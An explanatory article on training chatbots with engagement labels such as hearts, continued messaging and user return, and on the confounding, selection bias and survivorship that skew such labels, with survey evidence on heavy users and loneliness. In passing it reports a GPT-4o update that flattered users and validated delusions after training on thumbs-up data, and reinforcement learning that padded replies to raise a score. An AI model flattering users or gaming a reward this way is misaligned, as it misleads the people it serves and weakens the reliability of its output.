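# User selection and confounding in chatbot training data labelled by engagement

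## How user behaviour becomes a training label

A company that runs a chatbot keeps logs of its conversations, which show what each user did after each reply. Some users wrote back at once, some tapped a heart, and some closed the app and returned the following week. The company can turn this behaviour into an engagement label, a training label based on what the user did rather than on a judgement of the reply. The usual alternative is to pay people to read and rank replies, which is slow and expensive. Engagement labels arrive with the ordinary traffic, and they come from the people who use the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, emphasises this second advantage, arguing that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

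Some users chat for hours a day and would return tomorrow after almost any reply, while others try the app once. Users also ask for different things, so they receive different replies. A label that records whether a user returned therefore reflects both the user and the reply, and a model trained on millions of such labels may learn patterns in either.

### From a logged reply to a score

For example, a man opens a companion app late in the evening and tells his chatbot character that work went badly. The character has a written personality, and he has been talking to it for a month. The chatbot replies with some sympathy and a question. He taps a heart on that reply, sends five more messages, closes the app, and opens it again the next evening.

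Everything before the reply is its context: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, here the character's personality), the conversation history and the user's latest message. Companies usually trim the history; Han and colleagues kept up to ten turns. The log contains a context, a reply and some of the user's later behaviour, and a labelling rule converts that behaviour into a 1 or a 0.

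With enough of these rows the company trains a reward model, a model that scores a reply in its context. An early public account of the whole pipeline comes from Chai, an app on which people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. There Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, defined the score as the probability of a positive label, given the reply and the conversation before it. The reward model is typically a fairly small language model whose text output the engineers have replaced with a single number *p* between 0 and 1. For a row with label *y*, the standard training loss is

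−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is close to 1 for a positive row and close to 0 for a negative one. Nothing in this formula separates the reply from its context. If the context alone gives away that this user will be back, the reward model can lower its loss by relying on the context, and training will push it to do so.

The simplest way to use the score is to choose between the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. Chai's system wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. This method multiplies the computation needed for each message by the number of candidates.

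A company can also use the score to select training data. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CharacterFlywheel* at Meta, which offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They generated several candidate responses to each prompt drawn from user traffic, kept the best one if its score cleared a threshold, and trained the next version of the chatbot on those responses. Most of the score came from a model of annotators' preferences, supplemented by predictions of user behaviour.

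Reinforcement learning applies the score most directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Han and colleagues used their prediction of heart reactions as one such signal, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

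A flawed score does limited damage when it is only used to choose among four replies that the chatbot would have written anyway, but reinforcement learning can lead the chatbot to produce replies it would almost never have written. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in simulated conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Reinforcement learning on the score increased the average reply from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little of substance. For the released version, the team used a milder method in which they sampled alternative replies, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the chatbot to prefer the former.

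### Reactions, continuation and return

The man with the bad day at work left three traces, and each could serve as a label.

When a user reacts to a reply with a heart, there is little doubt about which reply the label belongs to. A heart or a thumbs-up is a borderline engagement label, since it is a kind of verdict as well as behaviour. Reactions are also scarce. Han and colleagues reported that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant received a heart, and they had to oversample those messages until they made up 10% of a training set of one million.

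A continuation label would use his five further messages. It marks a reply positive if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Irvine and colleagues called this number *K* and got their best results with *K* = 2. In a conversation with ten replies, that makes the first eight positive and the last two negative. Nie and colleagues instead recorded whether the user continued within ten minutes. Every reply gets a continuation label, and the user doesn't have to do anything extra. But the label's meaning is less certain than a heart's, because people also stop chatting when their bus arrives or when the chatbot has answered their question.

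A retention label marks a reply positive if the user's account was active again after a set time. Slingshot counts a user as returning if they send another message within one, three or seven days, with a gap of at least eight hours so that a long session is not counted as a return. Chai preferred to measure whether a user was active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

The longer the time between a reply and the outcome, the more replies share that outcome. Suppose the man receives two hundred replies in a month and is still active on day thirty. The training set needs a label for each reply, so the labelling rule has to spread this single outcome over all two hundred, including the dull ones and the one that annoyed him. Engineers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which steps deserve the credit, and the log contains very little information for doing that here.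 The problem also arises over shorter periods, as in Slingshot's three-week live test, where users averaged between eight and nine sessions each.

Some of the variation in whether users return is noise, which averages out over enough users. If one kind of reply brings people back slightly more often, and users receive it at random, the difference will eventually show. But no amount of data removes the confounding that arises when some kinds of users are consistently more likely to receive some kinds of replies.

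Zhu and colleagues found that return labels were of little help in choosing between replies. They trained one model to predict 39 aspects of later user behaviour, including whether the user returned within one, three and seven days, and used various combinations of these predictions to choose between candidate replies. When they used only the three return predictions, the median advantage of the selected candidate was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a composite of many behaviours. Part of that gap arises because the composite they went on to deploy adds up 26 predictions and the return score only three. Still, the predicted chance of return differed little between candidates. This could mean that a single reply has little effect on whether someone comes back within a week, or that the model had learned to predict return mostly from the context, which all the candidates shared.

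Han and colleagues cautioned that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. Irvine and colleagues called retention a challenging and expensive measure even for evaluation, because a chatbot has to serve the same group of users for the full thirty days.

### Coming back anyway

A hypothetical café shows what can go wrong. Anna makes the coffee on weekdays, when most customers are commuters, and Ben makes it on Saturdays, when most are tourists. The owner wants to know whose coffee brings people back, so he marks a cup as good if the customer returns within a week.

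The baseline return rate is 80% for commuters and 5% for tourists, meaning that these shares of each group would return regardless of who served them. For a chatbot, it is how often a user would come back regardless of which candidate reply they received.

Ben's coffee is better, and it brings back 5 more customers in every 100 from either group. The owner wants to measure this difference. The chatbot equivalent is the response effect, which is the change in a user's chance of returning caused by giving one reply instead of another in the same context.

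Anna and Ben now serve 100 people each. Anna gets 90 commuters and 10 tourists, and 72.5% of her cups earn the good mark. Ben gets 10 commuters and 90 tourists, and 17.5% of his do. The owner concludes that Anna's coffee is much better and tells Ben to copy it, which makes the coffee worse.

The owner was misled by a confounder, which is something that influences both which treatment a person gets and how things turn out, and so creates a correlation that is not an effect of the treatment. Whether customers commute determines which day they come in, and therefore who serves them, and it also determines whether they come back. Now suppose the owner can trace only customers who carry a loyalty card. These are mostly regulars, so the cups with a known outcome differ systematically from all the cups he wants to learn about. This is selection bias, and it would remain even if Anna and Ben swapped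 shifts at random.

In a chatbot's logs, context is a confounder because it is related to both the reply and whether the user returns. An affectionate message tends to get an affectionate reply. If the people who send affectionate messages are also the people who open the app every evening, affectionate replies will collect positive retention labels whether or not they brought anybody back. Nie and colleagues list "confounding context" among the faults of their own models of user behaviour. Selection also affects the labels, most visibly when they come from reactions, since users who press a heart are not a random sample of users.

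A reward model trained on such labels may give a reply a high score because the reply brings people back, or because the people who get such replies would have come back anyway. Both can contribute to the same score, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

Han and colleagues at Meta settled on hearts by comparing the reactions that new users gave on their first day with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a higher share of thumbs-down went with lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts a user sent on the first day and how often they generated images, which removes some of the difference between keen and casual users, but not all. A warm or enthusiastic person may both give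 more hearts and stay longer, without any reply having caused either. The correlation is a fair reason to prefer hearts over thumbs as a proxy for satisfaction, but it is only weak evidence that replies which earn hearts keep people on the app.

### Training on return and monitoring it

Among companies that have published their methods, Slingshot AI is the clearest case of training on whether users return. Its deployed composite gives positive weight to all three return predictions, and also includes predictions of whether the user agrees, complains or reports an insight. Zhu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that symptom questionnaires are a burden and many users drop out of them, that returns are logged automatically, and that nobody benefits from a mental-health service they have stopped using.

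Chai trained on whether users continued the conversation, whether they asked for a reply to be regenerated, and how many stars they gave. It measured thirty-day retention only in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system. Meta's character team used its continuation model to help select training data, but not in reinforcement learning, and compared finished versions in week-long A/B tests. For its general assistant, Meta used retention to help choose the training label, but not otherwise in training.

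OpenAI has acknowledged that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI describes return visits as a measure of usefulness rather than as a reward signal. It tests candidate versions on a small number of users and looks at feedback and "usage patterns", and *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests that return visits mattered more than OpenAI's accounts imply. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating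 user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and a version of the April update internally named "HH" won its A/B tests because users returned more often.

Comparing versions by return differs from training on return. Random assignment gives each version about the same mix of loyal and casual users, so a difference in return too large to be chance is an effect of the version. Logged replies lack this balance. A company that releases only the versions that raise return is still optimising for return, but it makes one decision per version, whereas a reward model scores every reply.

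Engagement data can also be used to find faulty equipment rather than to label replies for training, as OpenAI did with its coding agent, Codex. In the autumn of 2025, Codex users complained that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team's report on its search for a cause, describes predictive models that related hourly user retention to the model in use, the software version, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the customer's plan. Direct tests had shown slightly poorer performance on some older hardware, and the retention analysis lent this some support, so the team took the machines out of service. Confounding can mislead this kind of analysis too, since subscribers to an expensive plan may return more often whatever hardware serves them, but the team could check the correlation against its direct tests.

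## Which conversations supply the labels

A labelling rule determines whether one reply counts as a success. How often each user counts depends on how engineers divide the logs into rows. Chai's 2023 data release shows both choices in unusual detail. On its timeline, Chai Research, the firm behind the app, lists May 2023 for its first chatbot trained to make sessions less likely to end, and June 2023 for a reward model trained on 100 million signals. The company has since moved on to reinforcement learning and far larger models, so the release is now a historical record, but the arithmetic of counting rows is the same for large and small models.

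### One row for every reply

The release contains 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Each row gives the turn number, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for the reply to be regenerated, and the star rating if there was one. Chai entered each full conversation once for every chatbot reply. A conversation with a thousand replies therefore appears a thousand times, cut off after the first reply, then after the second, and so on.

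Irvine and colleagues used their cut-off *K* to turn these rows into continuation labels. In a conversation with *N* replies, the first *N* − *K* are labelled positive and the last *K* negative.

The formula printed in the paper differs slightly. It gives the positives as replies 1 to *N* − *K* + 1 and the negatives as replies *N* − *K* + 1 to *N*, so reply *N* − *K* + 1 is in both ranges. According to the surrounding text, when *K* = 1 a reply is positive if the user answers it at all, so the positives must be meant to stop at *N* − *K*.

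Under this rule every conversation longer than *K* replies supplies exactly *K* negatives, however long it runs. All the extra length turns into positives.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) also used such a rule in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, applying it with *K* = 1 to 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Their classifier read the conversation and the reply, and predicted with 68% accuracy whether the user would answer, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. They also tried requiring 2, 3, 5 or 10 further messages, but accuracy stayed below 60% and they dropped those labels.

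That result is some evidence against the worry that the text of a conversation shows who will stay. If it reliably did, the longer cut-offs should have been easy to predict. Companion apps may be different, since people there can write to the same character for months and reveal more about themselves.

### A few very long conversations

On 25 October 2022 Chai recorded 531,044 conversations in which the user had written at least once. Half of them had ten or fewer messages, counting both the user's and the chatbot's. Only 1.2% had more than 500 messages, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Reaching 5,000 in 24 hours would take a message every 17 seconds, so the longest conversations had presumably been going for many days.

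The shorter half of the conversations, about 265,000, contained at most 2.7 million messages, while the longest 0.1%, about 530, contained at least 2.7 million. If Chai had turned all of these conversations into rows, the longest 530 would have had about as much weight in the data as the shortest 265,000, allowing for rounding in the percentages.

Irvine and colleagues describe the tail as a power law with a slope of about −1.8, meaning that the number of conversations with *n* messages falls in proportion to *n*^−1.8. The total number of messages in those conversations therefore falls in proportion to *n*^−0.8. The sum of these terms grows without limit, so on the idealised curve the average length does not converge, and a few very long conversations can always shift it. To compare chatbots by average length, the team excluded conversations of more than 100 messages. The paper describes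 no similar limit for the reward model's training rows.

Under the continuation rule, a few long conversations can supply most of the positive labels. Suppose there are 100 conversations, 90 with 5 replies each and 10 with 200, and *K* = 1. Each short conversation gives 4 positives and 1 negative, while each long one gives 199 positives and 1 negative. The short conversations supply 360 positives in total and the long ones 1,990, so 85% of the positives come from ten conversations.

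In contrast, 90 out of 100 negatives come from the short conversations. The reward model would learn what a good reply looks like mostly from people who stayed, and what a bad one looks like mostly from people who left early. If these two groups talk about different things, the subject would help the model predict the label even if every reply were equally good.

In a blog post about its training data, Chai Research reported serving over 70 million replies a day, with roughly 11 replies per conversation. About 6 million replies a day were therefore the last in their conversation, so with *K* = 1 around nine rows in ten would be positive. Users regenerated about 20% of replies and edited 3%. A label based on regeneration is more balanced than one based on continuation, because a long conversation can contain many regenerated replies but has only one end.

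The company drew 170 million rows for training, sampling across dates and versions of the chatbot. The post mentions no step to balance the sample across users. Sampling rows at random does not balance it, because a user with a hundred times as many rows as another is a hundred times as likely to supply each row drawn.

### Counting users and counting rows

Retention labels create the same imbalance between users. Suppose an app has 10 heavy users who send 300 messages each and 90 light users who send 5 each. The chatbot's answer to each message becomes a row, which gets a positive label if the user is active again after thirty days. The return rate is 90% among heavy users and 30% among light users.

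| | Heavy users | Light users | All users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Users who return | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Rows | 3,000 | 450 | 3,450 |
| Positive rows | 2,700 | 135 | 2,835 |

Heavy users are 25% of the people who return, but they supply 95% of the positive rows. The positive rate is 36% by user and 82% by row.

The example assumes that, within each group, users who return and users who leave send the same number of messages. In practice, someone who gives up on the third day has had less time to write. If the leavers in both groups sent half as many messages as the table assumes, the positive rate by row would rise to about 90%.

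In general, if *m* is the number of messages a user sends and *r* is 1 for a user who returns and 0 for one who does not, then

positive rate by row = positive rate by user + Cov(*m*, *r*) / mean of *m*,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across users. In the example this is 0.36 + 15.9/34.5, or 0.82. Unequal volume alone does not create the gap. If heavy users were no more likely to return than anyone else, the covariance would be zero and the two rates would agree.

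Statisticians call this informative cluster size. A dentist who averages over all the teeth in a clinic gives less weight to the patients with the worst mouths, because those patients have fewer teeth left. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, a review of the problem, distinguishes an average that gives each patient equal weight from one that gives each tooth equal weight. Dividing each tooth's weight by the patient's number of teeth produces the first average. Doing the same with chatbot rows would bring the positive rate in the example back to 36%.

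Either count can be appropriate. Heavy users receive most of the replies, so a reward model that fits them well is accurate on most of the traffic. But a mismatch arises when a company trains on one count and its goal depends on the other. The reward model's training data counted each reply once, while Chai's main goal, thirty-day retention, counts each new user once.

How much this matters depends on whether heavy and light users respond differently. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* examines the equivalent problem in medical trials that patients can join again each time they fall ill. Patients with many episodes may simply do worse than others, or the treatment may work differently for them. Only the second possibility makes the average effect per episode differ from the average effect per patient when the effect is measured as a difference in success rates, but either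 one does when it is measured as an odds ratio.

The same holds for the response effect if chance alone decides which reply a user gets. A style of reply that raises everyone's chance of return by 2 percentage points has an average effect of 2 points both per user and per row. But suppose a friendly explanation of how the app works raises return by 10 points among the light users in the table and does nothing for the heavy ones. The average effect is then 9 points per user but 1.3 points per row. A team looking at the per-row average might drop the feature even though it helps nine users in ten.

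Repetition also makes the data look more informative than it is. The table has 3,450 rows but only 100 outcomes, because every row from the same user has the same label. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) shows how fragile findings from such data can be. It analyzed turn-by-turn statistics from 202 conversations with just four users, one of whom dominated the sample. Of 67 associations that looked significant when all turns were pooled, 35 remained significant after a correction for dependence between turns, and 8 of those 35 changed sign in at least one rerun that left out a single user. Four users is an extreme case, but a dataset with millions of rows can have the same weakness if a small group supplies most of its positives.

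There is a recent example of a company trying to correct the imbalance. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, describe the phone assistant Xiaobu, made by OPPO, which suggests a few queries when a user opens it. A small language model writes the suggestions and learns from whether users click on them. More active users generally click at a higher rate, so they contribute both more records and a larger share of positive ones. The team sorted users into groups by activity and gave each group's records the weight

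*w* = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5,

where both rates are in percent and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A group with an average click rate gets a weight of 1. If the average is 1%, a group that clicks 2% of the time gets about 0.77.

In an A/B test, adding this weight to the model raised the click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%. Almost all the gain came from users with below-average click rates in the past, whose rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%, while the rate for the others rose only from 2.01% to 2.03%. Without the weight, the more active users' clicks had probably kept the model from making suggestions that suited everybody else.

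These labels are clicks on suggestions, so the result may not hold when the label is whether users return after a reply. The correction is also mild, because the weights can only range from 0.5 to 1.5. Even if the heavy users in the table got a weight of 0.5 and the light users 1.5, heavy users would supply 87% of the positive weight, down from 95%.

### Late replies and recent accounts

A reply at turn 200 exists only if the user stayed for 200 turns. In the earlier example with *K* = 1, every row from the sixth reply onwards comes from the ten long conversations. Features typical of late turns, such as pet names or a shared backstory, therefore appear only in conversations with users who stayed.

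Chai's length distribution shows roughly how strong this filter is. Averaged over the first ten messages of a conversation, about 1 message in 13 was the last. Between the 11th and the 500th it was about 1 in 130, and between the 501st and the 5,000th about 1 in 1,800. By that stage, a continuation label is positive almost regardless of what the chatbot writes. Later versions of Chai's reward model took only the last 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, as input, so they could not determine the number of turns, but they may have detected features typical of long conversations.

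The falling risk has two possible explanations. Users who were never very interested may leave early, so that those who remain are increasingly loyal, or a long shared history may itself make people want to continue. The distribution is consistent with both. Only the first is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which the cases still under observation differ from those that dropped out.

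Survivorship also affects forecasts of who will cancel a subscription. *How Early Is Early Enough?* (2026) tested how many days of listening data a service needs to predict cancellations within 180 days. In one design, the researchers waited longer before making each forecast and kept only people who were still subscribed. This shifted the group towards "healthier survivors", and the forecasts could get worse despite the extra data on each person.

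Retention labels also take time to collect, so a user who joined last week has no thirty-day outcome yet. Even the shorter measure that Han and colleagues used, activity between days 8 and 14, takes up to two weeks to determine. The company can wait, but then its newest labels will be for replies from a chatbot it may have already replaced. Chai, for example, deployed a new model or training method every month from February to June 2023.

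Training before the outcomes are complete introduces another bias. Suppose a label is positive if the user returns within seven days, but the company collects its data after three. Users who have already returned are labelled positive, and everyone else is still pending. Dropping the pending rows leaves only positives. Counting them as negatives mislabels people who open the app every weekend and rewards replies that suit daily users.

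Cutting off label collection early can make a model only slightly worse. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) measured this effect on about 16 million advertising clicks, each of which could lead to a purchase up to thirty days later. After 12 hours, the available labels carried less than half the information they would carry after thirty days. Yet for short waiting times, a model trained on incomplete labels scored only about 2 points lower than one trained on the final labels, on a 100-point measure of how well it ranked buyers above non-buyers. Weighting the data to account for missing outcomes recovered part of the difference.

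Clicks are easier to label, however, because a purchase on the first day fixes the label permanently, whereas a user who is active on day three may still be inactive on day thirty.

Limits on use can also create false negatives. In October 2022 Chai allowed non-paying users 70 messages a day, and the distribution of conversation lengths has a spike at exactly 70, from people who used their whole allowance in one conversation. Under the continuation rule, the last reply before the limit would get a negative label, and with *K* = 2 so would the one before it, unless the user resumed that conversation before Chai collected the data. This is an inference from the rule, and the paper does not discuss how these cases were labelled. If it is right, some of the keenest free users were recorded as losing interest when the app cut them off, while equally keen paying users kept chatting and producing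 positive labels. Chai Research had relaxed the limit to 70 messages every three hours by early 2024.

### Ratings and missing feedback

Star ratings may not avoid these problems, even though users give them to individual replies. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one star (worst) to four (best). Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one.

Heavy users dominate these ratings as well. If the app picks replies at random, someone who receives 200 replies will see about ten rating requests, while someone who receives five has only a 23% chance of seeing any. Many users will also ignore the request. According to the company's blog post, users rated about 1% of all replies, so if that figure and the 5% describe the same period, users answered about one request in five.

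Chai's users regenerated about a fifth of all replies, but fewer than one in twenty of their ratings was below three stars. People sometimes regenerate a reply out of curiosity, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, and users may have liked most of what they read. Still, a user who dislikes a reply can regenerate it or close the app more quickly than they can fill in a rating.

If dissatisfied users are less likely to answer, the ratings are missing not at random, meaning that whether a reply gets a label depends on what the label would have been. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not fix this, because dissatisfied users would still be underrepresented.

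For most engagement labels no request goes out at all, and the company has to interpret silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as their example. They write the observed label as

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*,

where *Y*\* is 1 if the user was satisfied with the reply and *T* is 1 if the user was disposed to act on that satisfaction. The log contains a copy only when both are 1. A missing copy can mean that the reply was poor, or that it was a joke the user enjoyed and had no reason to paste anywhere.

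Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of casual replies, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 2% of the casual replies they like. If copying counts as a positive label, 30% of factual answers and 1.2% of casual replies get one. A reward model trained to treat every missing copy as a negative would predict that factual answers are 25 times as likely to please. Nie and colleagues found similar unevenness at Meta, where the ratio of positive to negative labels varied considerably between types of request, one of which was romantic role-play.

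Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by training two models together, one for satisfaction and one for the tendency to act on it. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities it uses are correct. This is hard to check from a log, which shows only how often users acted, and that rate is the product of the two probabilities. For example, users would copy 30% of replies if they liked 60% and copied half of those, or if they liked 30% and copied all of them.

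## Who the frequent and returning users are

Heavy users supply most of the rows in a chatbot's logs, and users who return supply all of the positive retention labels. This skews training more if these people differ from other users in what they talk about and what replies they get. People often picture the heavy user as a lonely person who talks to a chatbot instead of to other people.

That picture combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Lonely people may use chatbots more, which would mean they supply more rows. Using chatbots may make people lonelier, in which case some heavy users were not especially lonely when they signed up. Lonely users may also be more likely to return, which would make a larger share of their rows positive.

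### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI and researchers from the MIT Media Lab studied heavy users of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, a survey with 4,076 responses, and a randomised trial that 981 people completed.

The conversation analysis compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the feature's users. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study counted as a heavy user from then on. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and a language model checked each one for up to 25 emotional signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

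All 25 signs were more common among heavy users, but most heavy users rarely showed them. The team ranked about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English by how often each sign appeared in their conversations. For most signs, the majority of users had a rate close to zero, often below 1% of conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, about 600 people, and for a few of them the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

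The ranking orders users by the share of their conversations that were emotional, so those at the top did not necessarily talk the most. Emotional conversations are more likely than others to come from heavy users, though the typical heavy user seldom has them.

Pet names show how this could affect training labels, because they are part of the reply. ChatGPT used them more than twice as often in heavy users' conversations as in the comparison group's. If each group had supplied the same number of conversations, heavy users would have accounted for more than two-thirds of those containing a pet name. If heavy users are also more likely to return, the retention labels will favour pet names.

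The study also contains a clear case of self-selection. In an initial set of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs were between 3 and 10 times as common in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that the voice users' conversations were more emotional. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. The trial may have understated the effect of voice, since many participants had to discuss set topics. Still, someone with only the logs could easily have mistaken a difference between users for an effect of the product.

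The differences in the survey were much smaller. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey was optional and appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The respondents may therefore have differed from the heavy users whose conversations the team analysed.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice. Most participants used it for about the required total of 140 minutes, but a few used it for much longer. Among the tenth of participants who used it most, the most common combination was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, so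 a chatbot's design may help determine who becomes a heavy user.

Participants who had less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT for longer, but the correlation was only −0.09, so initial social contact accounted for less than 1% of the variation in time spent. Those who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations. Among participants who could choose their topics, small talk made up a growing share of conversations as time spent increased.

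By the end of the trial, participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less, and those who had spent the most time with ChatGPT were lonelier than the rest. These results don't show how ChatGPT affected them. Everyone in the trial used it, so the average changes may reflect trends in the wider population, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out. Participants also chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have used ChatGPT more.

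### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether AI use causes loneliness, by taking AI away from people who already use it. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices.

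Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The fourteen-day group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness. The groups also dropped out at different rates, with 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group completing the final survey of the two-week period.

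Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for company. When asked how often they used it for different purposes, 84.4% rated productivity highest, and only 3.2% of the conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for recipes and ideas when they didn't have AI. ChatGPT may therefore have been replacing ordinary requests for help, which can also be a form of human contact.

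Daily time spent with a chatbot had almost no relationship with how much giving up AI reduced loneliness (β = 0.002, p = 0.965). If each additional hour made people lonelier, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from stopping. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). If that coefficient is per standard deviation of account length, giving up AI reduced loneliness by about 0.21 for someone one standard deviation above the average, and by almost nothing for someone one standard deviation below it.

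This experiment distinguishes heavy daily use from long-term use, which the picture of the lonely heavy user merges. A person can use ChatGPT for hours a day after joining last month, or for twenty minutes a day over three years. The first person contributes many rows of data quickly, while the second has already shown a tendency to return. In the experiment, giving up AI affected people with older accounts more, whatever their daily use.

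Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so stopping changes more of their day. But they could not randomly assign account age, and people who joined early and stayed may differ from newer users in other ways. The result also shows only that loneliness fell more among long-standing users, not that they were lonelier to begin with.

The contrast between account length and daily time is also less certain than the two p-values suggest. If the estimates are treated as independent and on the same scale, they differ by roughly 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so the experiment could not compare heavy users with very light ones. It also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, who may have been among the most attached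 users.

### Loneliness and the amount of use

Surveys disagree about whether lonely people use chatbots more. Greenwood and Shang (*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, 2026) asked 361 American users of chatbots such as ChatGPT how often they used them, and found no relationship between frequency of use and loneliness. But lonelier respondents were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans.

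A link between loneliness and chatbot use is more likely in companion apps, but the results there are mixed as well. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Loneliness had no significant correlation with how often they used the chatbots, and a significant but weak one (0.10) with how long their sessions lasted.

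Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, found a stronger relationship among 843 users aged 18 to 29. Loneliness correlated at 0.35 with a scale of companion use, but part of that scale measures why people use the apps rather than how much, with statements such as "I also use AI simply for chatting and companionship". The correlation between loneliness and hours of use per day was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation.

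Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement. Xiao recruited people who used apps designed mainly for everyday chat and emotional exchange. Many of the people in Liu and colleagues' survey had come to companion chatbots for other reasons. Curiosity about the technology made up 31% of the reasons respondents gave for starting, and companionship made up 12%. Companionship made up 10% of their reasons for continuing. Loneliness may correlate more strongly with the amount of use when most of that use is social.

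The purpose of use shows a more consistent pattern. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters and other personas. The size of a person's social network was not significantly related to how intensively they used the service (p = 0.672), but people with smaller networks were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship, and they disclosed more about themselves. This is indirect evidence about how many messages lonely people send, because people with few close contacts may not feel lonely, and the intensity scale covers emotional connection and daily routine as well as frequency.

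In the same survey, more intensive users reported higher well-being, so they don't fit the picture of the lonely heavy user especially well. People who chose companionship as their main purpose fit it better, since they reported lower well-being, but they made up only 11.8% of participants. Many others still described their chatbots in words such as "friend", which suggests that a single question about purpose misses some social use.

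A single survey cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, so for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed people every four months, and between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially in each survey.

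People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. The relationship ran both ways only when isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more social use later, but use did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

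Evidence that lonely people use chatbots more overall is weak and inconsistent, but there is reasonably good evidence that they use them more for company. The claim that use increases loneliness has moderate support, mainly because Zhao and colleagues tested it by random assignment. Their participants used ChatGPT largely for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companion apps.

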